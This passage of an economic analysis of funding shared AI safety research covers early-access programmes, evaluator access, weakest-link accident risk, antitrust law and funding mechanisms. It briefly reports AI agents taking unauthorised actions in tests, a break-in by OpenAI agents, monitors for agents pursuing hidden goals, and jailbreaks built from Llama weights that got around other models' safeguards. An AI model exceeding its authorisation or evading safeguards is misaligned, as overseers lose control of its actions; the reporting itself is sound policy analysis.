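| Admitted | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | About 20 companies |
| Criterion | Harm that an attack on their software could do | Approval by the US government |
| Planned length | "Many months" | A few weeks |
| Price | Up to $100 million of free credits, then $25 per million tokens of input and $125 of output | $5 per million tokens of input and $30 of output for the largest model |

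Nobody appears to have bought a place in either programme. Partners might pay for tokens, as any customer does, but they paid no entry fee and did not have to fund research. Amazon and Google, whose shares in Anthropic had already brought them other privileges, were Glasswing partners. But they also run software that much of the world relies on, so they would have qualified without the shares.

However, Glasswing's partners also contributed. A company that repairs a flaw in widely used software protects itself and everyone else who runs it, so the repair is a joint product in Cornes and Sandler's sense. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. It also asked partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report. Spread evenly over the first 50 organisations, the credits would come to $2 million each. In this case,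 access served more to make contributing cheaper than to reward it.

The partners' lead was short. On 9 June, about nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, although it soon had to take the model offline. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone within weeks, and said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that government approval of this kind should not become the long-term default.

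Over the summer the government began deciding who could join Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which cites CNBC. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top level of a larger three-tier scheme. Security professionals apply by describing their organisation, work and precautions. If Anthropic accepts them, its software blocks fewer of their requests. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company reviews every new applicant for the top tier together with the US government, and can narrow or withdraw anyone's access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier.

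A laboratory studying whether models deceive their users would not have met Glasswing's original criterion, no matter how careful its security, because a major attack on its code would not affect 100 million people. But Anthropic said in June that later expansions would give priority to "safety testers", infrastructure providers and maintainers of shared software.

### What evaluators can do in a week

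Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were getting more access than before, particularly to models' written reasoning, but that access was still inconsistent. Developers gave evaluators little technical information, much of which they could not verify, and days rather than weeks to finish their work. Making the 600,000 attempts from the earlier example in five days would require 83 requests a minute, day and night, which would leave a researcher no time to read the answers or design new tests in response.

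The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without spelling out what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
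| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

These levels are based on developers' reports, existing standards, earlier research and talks with experts. Some practical obstacles to AL3 are still considerable. Outsiders can study a model without copying it by running their tests inside a sealed computing environment, but current versions need everyone involved to be online at the same time.

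More access could help evaluators avoid both missed dangers and false alarms. An evaluator who can't switch off a model's safeguards may conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability when it is only refusing to use it. One who has no time to repeat a surprising result may report a danger that isn't there. Developers therefore have their own reason to grant more access, and some have done so. METR, another independent evaluator, has said that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release.

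### Could a research fund offer models to its donors?

Suppose a fund wants to pay for another $12 million research project. It offers four banks early use of a developer's next model, so that they can repair their software before criminals get a similar model, and each bank agrees to pay $3 million. Admitting a bank costs the developer $1 million in vetting, support and risk of leaks. The research is worth $3 million to the developer. The table compares this arrangement with selling early access to the banks directly, in millions of dollars.

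| | Developer sells access itself | Developer gives access to the fund's donors |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the banks | 12 | 0 |
| Cost of admitting them | −4 | −4 |
| Benefit from the research | 0 | 3 |
| Developer's gain or loss | 8 | −1 |

The developer would be $9 million better off selling the access and ignoring the fund. Although the banks pay into the fund, the developer is in effect the donor. Early access stops the banks from free-riding only if the developer chooses not to free-ride itself.

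The developer may not want to be seen auctioning a dangerous model to the highest bidder, or the government may forbid the sale. If the developer would never have sold the access, joining the scheme costs it only $1 million overall, which the fund could cover.

The fund would still have trouble finding donors. The banks and software companies with the strongest need for Mythos Preview got it without paying for research, and a bank that expects the same treatment next time has no reason to give the fund $3 million. A rule that made a hospital system wait because it had not donated would also be hard to defend. The remaining potential donors are users with a weaker need for access and some whom the developer would rather not admit.

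The fund also can't be sure of delivering the access it promises. If there is a one in four chance that a government will block it, each bank's place is worth $2.25 million instead of $3 million, and the four together will pay only $9 million. Foreign donors would have particular reason to hesitate after AISI's experience in September.

An insurer that covers damage caused by AI would fit the scheme better. It would learn something useful from testing a model early, it doesn't build rival models, and it has no obvious claim to free access as a defender. But few funders are like this, and a developer could still sell them early access directly.

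### Paying in access instead of cash

The developer makes the main sacrifice in granting early access, so a research fund could count that access as the developer's contribution. Charities that fund safety research don't need early access themselves, but their grants will achieve more if the researchers they support can study the latest model.

Developers already donate model credits. In August 2026 Anthropic set up a $35 million fund, paid out in Claude credits, to help open-source programmers fix security flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). If a dollar of credit costs a developer 40 cents to supply, a gift of that size costs it $14 million, or more if the recipients would otherwise have bought the tokens. Credits also can't pay salaries, and they steer researchers towards the donor's own models. A fund that counted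 credits at face value would let developers contribute at a lower real cost than members that paid cash.

Only a model's developer can offer reduced safeguards, fine-tuning and access to the model's internal workings. This access becomes more useful as other funders pay for better research, and complements of this kind can lead contributors to give more when others do. The Frontier Model Forum already requires members to support testing by outsiders. It could also set a minimum as part of each member's dues, such as AL2 access for four weeks before every major release.

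A developer that donates model access should not choose the recipients, because it could favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. An independent fund could choose them on the merits of their proposals, with the developer able to object only on security grounds. The developer would also benefit, since the researchers would find faults in its product.

### Evaluators who fear losing access

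An evaluator that depends on developers for access to their models has a reason to avoid offending them. Suppose publishing a damning report carries a 10% risk of losing access to the developer's next ten models. On average, the evaluator would lose one evaluation by publishing, so it might soften or delay its criticism even if the developer never makes a threat. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said of AISI that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

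AISI's record is more encouraging. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the White House's request is enough to explain that, and there is no evidence of retaliation. Still, outsiders would find it hard to tell if a developer did retaliate. Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly, and the British government won't routinely say which models AISI has received.

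A government institute can also cope with losing access to a developer's models more easily than a private evaluator that needs early access to attract its next grant or client. Longer agreements would help. A developer could promise access to every major model for three years, with a list of permitted reasons for refusing, such as a security breach or a government order. Evaluators could then publish which version of each model they received, how many days they had and which requests the developer refused, so that people relying on their results could at least see the refusals.

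## When excluding non-funders makes everyone less safe

Funders who keep a safety tool from a rival take a risk with the rival's product, whereas a developer that shuts out an evaluator takes a risk with its own. If the rival's product causes an accident, the funders may be harmed too. How much they are harmed depends on how different developers' safety efforts combine.

### Totals, best shots and weakest links

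Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that other rules are possible.

| Rule | Amount that everybody gets | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Repairing flaws in shared software, where every repair helps |
| Best shot | The largest x | Inventing a test for deception, where one good test is enough |
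| Weakest link | The smallest x | Refusing to help build a weapon, when a criminal can try every model |

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. A storm that tops the lowest wall floods the whole island, however high the other walls are.

Inventing a safety tool is a best-shot problem, because a second tool that does the same job adds little. Using it can be a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least protected developer. Free-riding mostly hinders invention, while excluding non-funders does harm later, when some developers have to work without the tool.

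Theory also predicts less free-riding on weakest-link goods than on the others, because a player who gives less than everyone else lowers what everyone gets, including that player. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments where players chose one after another. Free-riding was worst for best-shot goods.

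The student teams in Valencia gave least when only the lowest contribution counted, which seems to contradict this. But team members chose without seeing their teammates' choices, and a player who expected somebody else to give little had no reason to give much. Mistrust therefore probably explains more of the result than free-riding does. If so, developers facing a weakest-link risk need reassurance that the others will be careful, and a club that withholds its safety tool makes that reassurance harder to give.

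### Six developers and one accident

Suppose that a developer without a certain safety tool has a 5% chance of causing a major accident during the years when the tool is useful, and that the tool cuts this to 1%. If k of the six developers use it, and accidents at different companies are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

P(k) = 1 − 0.99ᵏ × 0.95⁶⁻ᵏ

| Developers using the tool | Chance of at least one accident |
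|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5% |
| 3 | 16.8% |
| 4 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 5.9% |

When three funders keep the tool to themselves, an accident is almost three times as likely as when all six companies have it. Improving the funders' version hardly helps. Even if that version made the funders perfectly safe, the other three companies would still leave a 14.3% chance of an accident, so the industry would be safer if everyone used an imperfect tool.

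If an accident costs every developer $100 million through lost sales and stricter regulation, excluding three rivals costs each funder about $11 million on average. By the earlier figures, being ahead of those rivals is worth only $1.2 million to a funder of the testing platform and $3.6 million to a funder of the contract-winning technique. Excluding them therefore leaves the funders worse off, even before counting any harm to the public.

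The developers outside the club may also be the ones that most need the tool. An entry fee keeps out whoever values the product least, and a company that doesn't worry about accidents won't value a safety tool much. Suppose one of the six is careless, with a 20% chance of an accident that the tool would cut to 4%. Excluding only this company raises the overall chance of an accident from 8.7% to 23.9%, while excluding only one of the careful companies raises it to 12.4%.

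Accident risks are unlikely to be independent across AI developers, because they train similar models in similar ways. At the other extreme, a single event might make every unprotected model fail at once. In that case, which matches Hirshleifer's weakest link exactly, the chance of an accident would be 5% whether one developer lacked the tool or all six did, and 1% only if they all had it.

### Which AI risks fit the pattern

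Misuse is a good example of a risk that excluding non-funders can worsen for everyone. Somebody who wants help making a weapon needs only one model that provides it, so better safeguards on five models achieve little if a sixth, equally capable model lacks them. A weak model with poor safeguards matters much less.

One company's choices can also weaken its rivals' safeguards. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama model to build attacks that got around the safety restrictions on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, even though the developers of those three models had kept their own weights private.

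Loss of control over a very capable model would fit too, if the damage spread beyond the company that built it. An accident would also fit if it turned the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power.

Many everyday failures, such as a model deleting a customer's files or giving bad tax advice, mainly harm the customer and the developer. Rivals may even gain business. Funders can therefore withhold a tool that prevents such failures without endangering themselves, though the excluded company's customers still suffer. Model theft is a mixed case, because the owner loses its investment first but the thieves could then use the model against anybody.

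Sharing a tool also doesn't guarantee that the most careless developers will use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If the careless developer in the example refused the tool even for free, giving it to the two other outsiders would still cut the overall risk from 30% to 24%. But it wouldn't reduce the risk at all if that risk depended only on the least safe developer, as it does in the strict weakest-link case.

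### Why the threat to withhold is hard to believe

The funders' losses from exclusion create a problem before anybody has paid for the research. Suppose three developers have spent $12 million on the testing platform and it works. They can't get the money back, so all that matters now is whether they gain by letting the other three use it. If D is what an accident costs each developer, a funder prefers to give the platform away when

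D × [P(3) − P(6)] > the value of being ahead of three rivals

The term in brackets is about 0.11 and the lead is worth $1.2 million, so the funders will share if an accident would cost each of them more than $11 million. For the contract-winning technique, the threshold is $33 million, assuming it reduces accidents equally well. Any disastrous accident would cost a large AI company far more than either amount.

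The other developers can work this out in advance. If they expect the funders to share the finished platform, they compare

join: s + u − 12/m

stay out: s + u

As before, s is the benefit of a safer industry, u is the value of using the tool, and m is the number of funders. Non-funders now get both s and u, so all a developer gets by joining is a bill for 12/m million dollars. Each developer refuses to pay unless it thinks the project will collapse without its money. The threat to exclude non-funders was supposed to stop free-riding, but nobody believes it, especially for the tools that prevent the worst accidents.

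The funders could sell the platform to the outsiders instead of giving it away, but they would be in a poor bargaining position, because each outsider knows that the funders would rather give it the platform for free than see it go without. A developer that fears an accident might pay a fair price anyway, but a careless one might demand payment for installing the platform. Profit shares therefore have the same problem as exclusive access for weakest-link risks.

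Real consortia have tended to open up after their funders had paid. SEMATECH loosened its one-year rule, and the Frontier Model Forum planned to share information with non-members. SEMATECH made its change because its suppliers were losing sales, not for safety, so its example doesn't prove the argument. Developers considering a new consortium could still reasonably expect its rules to loosen.

### Three ways to keep a reward for funders

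If the tool's value halves each year, as in the earlier example, a six-month lead is worth 29% as much to funders as permanent exclusivity. If the tool would prevent accidents at a steady rate for five years, excluding non-funders for six months adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident, compared with 11 for permanent exclusion.

This is a much better bargain, but it only partly solves the credibility problem. Funders would now rather release the testing platform immediately if an accident would cost more than $32 million, up from $11 million, which is still small for a disaster. Much of the danger may also come around the launch of a new model. If an excluded developer launches one during those six months, it could take much of the risk without the tool. A sensible agreement would end the lead before that launch, or let any developer use the tool to check a model it is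 about to release.

The funders could sign a binding contract not to share the tool for two years, but it would hold only as long as one of them wanted to enforce it, and all three would be glad to cancel it. They could avoid that by giving control to an outside organisation with instructions to refuse every request. That organisation would then have to withhold a tool that might prevent a disaster, against the wishes of everyone who had paid for it. After an accident, the victims' lawyers would want the contract as evidence.

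A club that runs many projects might withhold a tool to protect its reputation, since developers that got this year's tool free would expect next year's free too. But if an accident cost $100 million, each funder would be accepting an average loss of $11 million to defend a funding system in which its share of a project is only $4 million.

**Withholding only what has commercial value.** Suppose the platform consists of a safety test, which lowers the chance of an accident, and software that runs the test automatically and saves each developer $2.5 million in staff time. The funders publish the test and keep the software. Non-funders can be just as safe, at greater expense, so the funders lose nothing by refusing to share the software. Their threat to withhold it is therefore believable, however terrible an accident would be. If all six developers fund the project, each pays $2.0 million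 for software worth $2.5 million.

Training courses, technical support and fuller diagnostic reports could serve the same purpose. But convenience affects whether people use a test. If the clumsy version leaves outsiders with a 3% chance of an accident each, instead of 1%, three funders and three outsiders face an 11.4% chance of at least one accident. That is about halfway between the risk when everything is shared and the risk when nothing is. The approach also fails when a tool's commercial value is the same as its safety value, as with a method for making an AI agent reliable enough to work in a hospital.

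This seems the most promising of the three because it removes the funders' reason to break their word. Adding a short lead can help if the risk during that time is small.

### Reasons to withhold safety knowledge anyway

Some safety knowledge, such as a collection of working jailbreaks, helps developers repair their models but is also useful to attackers. In the example, giving the tool to the sixth developer lowers the chance of an accident by 3.8 percentage points. If the tool were a list of jailbreaks, sharing it would still be worthwhile unless there were roughly a 4% or greater chance that the sixth developer would leak it to someone who then caused a disaster.

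This is a strong argument for checking recipients' security, but a poor one for charging them. A rich company can have careless staff, and a small laboratory that can't afford the fee may guard its secrets well.

Safety research may also speed up the development of more capable models, which makes funders reluctant to share it with rivals. But in Gan's three-company scenario, companies that keep their discoveries private devote half their computing power to making models more capable, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company published every such discovery immediately, none could get ahead by discovering more. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research, because that research would advance everyone's models. They would slow down to the pace that a common limit would set, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%.

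That is an idealised case, and Gan notes that real publication falls short of it. Companies keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what other companies publish. A delay before publication also brings back part of the contest, because the publishing company has a head start until then. Priority access creates this kind of delay. Gan's result gives reason to doubt that sharing always fuels a race, but it hardly justifies publishing everything.

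Another worry is that a company given a better safety tool will use it to go faster, as a driver with good brakes might. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across a range of larger improvements, this response cancels between about a quarter and a third of the safety gain.

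At the upper end of that range, any of the six developers using the tool would have a 2.4% chance of an accident instead of 1%. The chance of at least one accident would be about 13% if all six had the tool and 20% if only three did, so sharing would still help a lot. Sharing would backfire only if the recipients became so reckless that they were more dangerous with the tool than without it, which does not happen in Gan's published scenarios.

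The best theoretical argument for a head start comes from the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), which research on the Windfall Clause adapted. In that model, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead (Δ) divided by its fear of a rival's victory (e), because a larger lead lets it take more care. If e is 0.6 and exclusive use of a tool widens the lead from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 50% to 67%.

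However, this works only if the tool widens the gap between the top two developers. If both fund the project, neither gains on the other, and the formula gives no benefit. The model also counts only accidents caused by the winner. If a developer in fourth place can cause the disaster, increasing the leader's lead is not enough to prevent it.

Exclusion could also make that fourth developer more dangerous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) describes how one company that cuts its spending on safety can gain ground in a race and push its rivals to do the same. A tool that lets its funders work faster could put similar pressure on everyone without it. If the three outsiders took less care over safety to keep up, and each one's chance of an accident rose from 5% to 7%, the overall chance would rise from 16.8% to 22%. Such a reaction is plausible, but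 nobody has measured how strong it is among AI developers.

### What American law lets a consortium withhold

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, without asking whether they did any good (*per se*). Courts judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits to competition against harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that most joint safety work would probably pass this test, but that fear of a lawsuit may still deter developers.

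A company acting alone can usually keep its inventions from rivals, but competitors who agree to keep something from another competitor take a greater legal risk. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news cooperative whose members could not sell its news to non-members and could obstruct competitors that wanted to join. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court was more lenient towards a buying cooperative that had expelled a shop. It held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or exclusive control of something that others need in order to compete.

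By that standard, a consortium could probably offer time-saving software only to its members, but it would have more trouble defending exclusive control of the only safety test that large customers accept. Lawsuits are most likely over the tools that would earn the most money through exclusion.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research consortia some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge the research of a joint venture formed by contract by its effects on competition (the "rule of reason"), so they cannot treat it as illegal *per se*. A venture that notifies the government can also limit its potential damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. If it lost a suit to a rival with $20 million in losses, it would owe $20 million instead of $60 million. A consortium that wins in court may be able to recover its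 legal fees.

The Act expressly lets a venture work on a "protected and proprietary basis" and license the results. Members can keep their findings secret or charge outsiders for them, and the Act doesn't require them to license anything. But the venture can still lose an antitrust case if the secrecy does more harm to competition than the research does good.

Some terms fall outside the Act's protection:

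- exchanging information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require;
- dividing markets between members;
- restricting how members market or supply products, with certain exceptions.

Felstead expects the protection to cover joint test design and the exchange of technical benchmarks, but not an agreement to pause development. A rule stopping members from offering outsiders safety tools they developed separately would also be hard to bring under the protection. Because that protection applies to people making or carrying out a contract, it might not cover an informal exchange of findings.

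Until recently, official guidelines from 2000 also described research collaborations as safe from challenge if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. A group of three funders out of six might have qualified if each of the three outsiders ran comparable research, but a group of all six could not have. The guidelines therefore most clearly protected the arrangement that leaves the most developers without the tool. Felstead doubts that this exception would have helped frontier developers much.

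The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still working on new ones in July.

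### The fight over an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Within a week, four customers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this made the customers' subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

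Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, and treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The complaint demands triple damages. The case concerns the pace of development, not access to research, but it is a warning to any consortium that private plaintiffs can sue even if officials approve of the cooperation.

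Officials have been wary of an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while lobbying for regulation (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

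A consortium that only does safety research may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that a Supreme Court decision about engineers may not permit weighing safety against lost competition.

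If that expert is right, funders may not be able to justify keeping rivals out by arguing that exclusivity makes the world safer. A more promising defence is that nobody would have paid for the tool without some exclusivity, because a new product benefits competition. But that defence is only as strong as the evidence that exclusivity was necessary, and funders who could have withheld just the time-saving software would struggle to explain why they withheld the safety test.

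A consortium can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. The letter doesn't bind the Department later or stop anyone else from suing. A draft bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, would exempt exchanges of information meant to reduce the risks of frontier models. As Felstead quotes it, the exemption would cover providing or exchanging information and assistance, so it would not protect a consortium for refusing to share its findings.

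### The European rule on partners' access

European law focuses more on fairness within the consortium. Commission Regulation 2023/1066 is a *block exemption*, which automatically exempts a category of research agreements from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. To qualify, an agreement must give all partners full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use, as soon as the results are available. Partners can charge each other for access, but not so much that the price effectively prevents it. Exceptions include universities that agree to use the results only for research, and partners that divide the commercial work between them.

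This condition protects only the partners, so six developers could share a tool among themselves and withhold it from a seventh without breaking it. But they could not give the largest contributor a six-month lead over the smallest and still rely on the exemption. In experiments, ranked access encouraged people to contribute, but the condition rules it out, at least when the tool is the final result of joint research. A membership scheme with bronze, silver and gold levels would need some other legal basis.

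The exemption also covers competitors only if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign. A consortium of the leading AI developers would probably exceed this. Its agreement could still be legal, but the partners would have to assess it themselves and be ready to show that its benefits reached consumers, that its restrictions were necessary and that enough competition remained. Keeping a safety test from a small rival would make all three harder to show. Offering the test to every developer on the same terms would remove the rival's most obvious complaint.

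## Funding research without excluding anyone

Offering a safety test to every developer on the same terms avoids leaving a rival unprotected, but it gives funders nothing exclusive for their money. The money then has to come from donors who want the research done anyway, or from an arrangement that makes refusing to pay unattractive.

### Two voluntary funds

The AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced AI. It has had more than $10 million in funding since it began in October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn.

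The Fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025 it announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, including one by Apollo Research to build monitors that catch AI agents pursuing hidden goals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). It chose them from over 100 proposals. If the rejected projects had the same average cost, funding them all would have taken roughly another $40 million, though some surely deserved rejection.

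The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the Fund until June 2025, when the Institute announced that it was closing down. The Forum now manages the Fund itself and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. This puts the developers' own association in charge of grants to organisations that may test its members' models, as Apollo does.

The Alignment Project is larger, with more than £27 million (about $36 million). The UK AI Security Institute created it in 2025 to fund alignment research. The institute lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the project's backers, as well as Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities and venture investors.

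The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, when the government said a second round would open that summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The subjects include cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. Some of this work may take many years to produce anything a developer can use, so open grants suit it better than a promise of early access.

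OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, which would pay for a dozen projects at the average cost. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the money does not influence the selection process and only lets AISI fund more of the projects that have already passed review. That is believable for the first round, because the experts had reviewed the proposals before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI could still have some influence over which subjects later rounds cover, because it might give again. AISI also tests OpenAI's models, so it has a second reason to keep the company's goodwill.

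### What the donors get out of it

OpenAI says it gives because outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, which would matter a great deal if today's methods stopped working on more capable models. Other developers would benefit just as much from what those researchers found, so this reason alone still leaves each developer tempted to let somebody else pay.

The donors probably get some private benefits too, including publicity. Britain's deputy prime minister announced OpenAI's and Microsoft's support at an international summit. Funding outside researchers also helps a company meet people it might want to hire and stay on good terms with a government that could regulate it. In Cornes and Sandler's terms, these benefits are joint products of the donation.

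But the private benefits depend more on being a donor than on how much a company gives. The British announcement named both companies in its headline but gave a figure only for OpenAI. If a company gets most of the credit for its first few million dollars, it has little reason to give ten times as much.

The sums are tiny beside the companies' income. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its revenue at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. At that rate, the company takes in $7.5 million in a little over three hours, and the whole Alignment Project would cost it less than a day's revenue. This suggests that reputation and goodwill have so far brought in very little money for research that everyone can use. It doesn't measure how much OpenAI cares about safety, since the company also does its own research.

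Google and Meta are not on the Alignment Project's list of backers, but they can read the published results like anyone else. They may be spending the money on their own research instead.

Some philanthropists give far more. Coefficient Giving, a large American foundation, made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at OpenAI's request. The grant is about as large as the entire Alignment Project. A foundation that wants to protect the public counts benefits to everyone, so it keeps giving past the point where a single developer would stop.

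*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If 1% of that went to safety research, it would pay for 11 Alignment Projects a year. But the forecast depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public, and Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their valuations. A serious accident could sink their share prices and reduce donors' wealth just when the need for research was most obvious.

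### Paying developers to make a pledge

Developers sometimes don't fund shared safety research because they expect others not to, even when they would all gain if they all paid. Crowdfunding websites address this problem with *assurance contracts*, in which pledges are binding only if enough people make them.

The $10 million project is worth $3 million to each of five developers. If the contract needs all five signatures, each developer pledges $2 million and stands to gain $1 million. A developer that expects someone else to refuse neither gains nor loses by signing, so it may not bother. If every developer thinks this way, the project fails.

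The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises to pay everyone who signs a bonus if the contract doesn't get enough signatures. Suppose the bonus is $0.1 million. Each signer pays $2.1 million if the contract needs five signatures, or $2.6 million if it needs four. The table shows one developer's gain in millions of dollars.

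| Other developers that sign | Five needed: sign | Five needed: refuse | Four needed: sign | Four needed: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

When the contract needs five signatures, each funder does better by signing, whatever the others do. Economists call this a *dominant strategy*. All five sign, so the organiser never pays the bonus. It collects $10.5 million, spends $10 million on the research and keeps $500,000 for taking the risk.

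When the contract needs only four signatures, a developer that is sure the others will sign does better by refusing. The project should still go ahead, because signing is worthwhile as long as fewer than four have signed. But one developer gets the research for free, and the contract doesn't determine which one.

Bonuses seem to work in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* that bonuses could raise the success rate of fundraising campaigns by half or more. Paying bonuses only to people who pledged early worked as well as paying everyone, and cost less.

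Any one developer can veto the five-signature contract. A company that values the research at only $1 million will refuse to pay $2.1 million, and the organiser will owe the other four a total of $0.4 million. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of valuing the research enough to sign, all five sign 59% of the time, and the organiser makes about $140,000 on average. If the chance is 80%, all five sign 33% of the time, and the organiser loses about $70,000 on average.

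A charity should gladly accept that bet, even though a business might not. The charity would spend $70,000 on average for a one-in-three chance of getting a $10 million project that needs no grant.

A bigger problem arises if the first offer fails. The project would still be worth $15 million to the group, so the organiser would be tempted to return with an offer that needs only four signatures. A developer that foresees this can refuse the first offer and hope to get $3.0 million of research for free, instead of a net gain of $0.9 million. The contract works only if developers believe that the organiser will abandon a worthwhile project. That is hard to believe of a safety charity, for much the same reason that nobody believes funders who threaten to withhold a tool that prevents disasters.

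### Quadratic funding

In *quadratic funding*, a sponsor adds money to people's contributions, and adds the most where many people have contributed. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl set out the method in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). If the contributors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The contributors pay their part of F and the sponsor pays the rest. Figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

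| Contributions | Contributors pay | Sponsor adds | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gives 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Two developers give 2.5 each | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Five developers give 1 each | 5 | 20 | 25 |

A project gets a large subsidy if all five developers want it, because each would otherwise ignore the benefit to the other four. It gets no subsidy if only one developer wants it, since that developer already has a full incentive to pay for it.

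The formula makes up for free-riding exactly, at least in theory. An extra dollar from contributor i raises the project's funding by

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ

dollars. In Bergstrom's square-root example with five people, the right amount of the public good was 6.25 units, but each person acting alone would stop at a quarter of a unit. Under quadratic funding, each of the five still contributes a quarter of a unit, and the project receives (5 × 0.5)² = 6.25. At that point, one more unit from any of them would add five units to the project, each worth 0.2 to that person. The gain just equals the cost of 1, so nobody wants to give more or less. In general, contributors who follow their own interests end up satisfying Samuelson's rule.

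However, the five people paid for only 1.25 of those 6.25 units, and the sponsor had to provide the other 5. With n equal contributors, the sponsor's share is 1 − 1/n, which is 80% for five developers. Quadratic funding is therefore a way for a government or a rich foundation to decide where to spend its money, but it does little to raise money.

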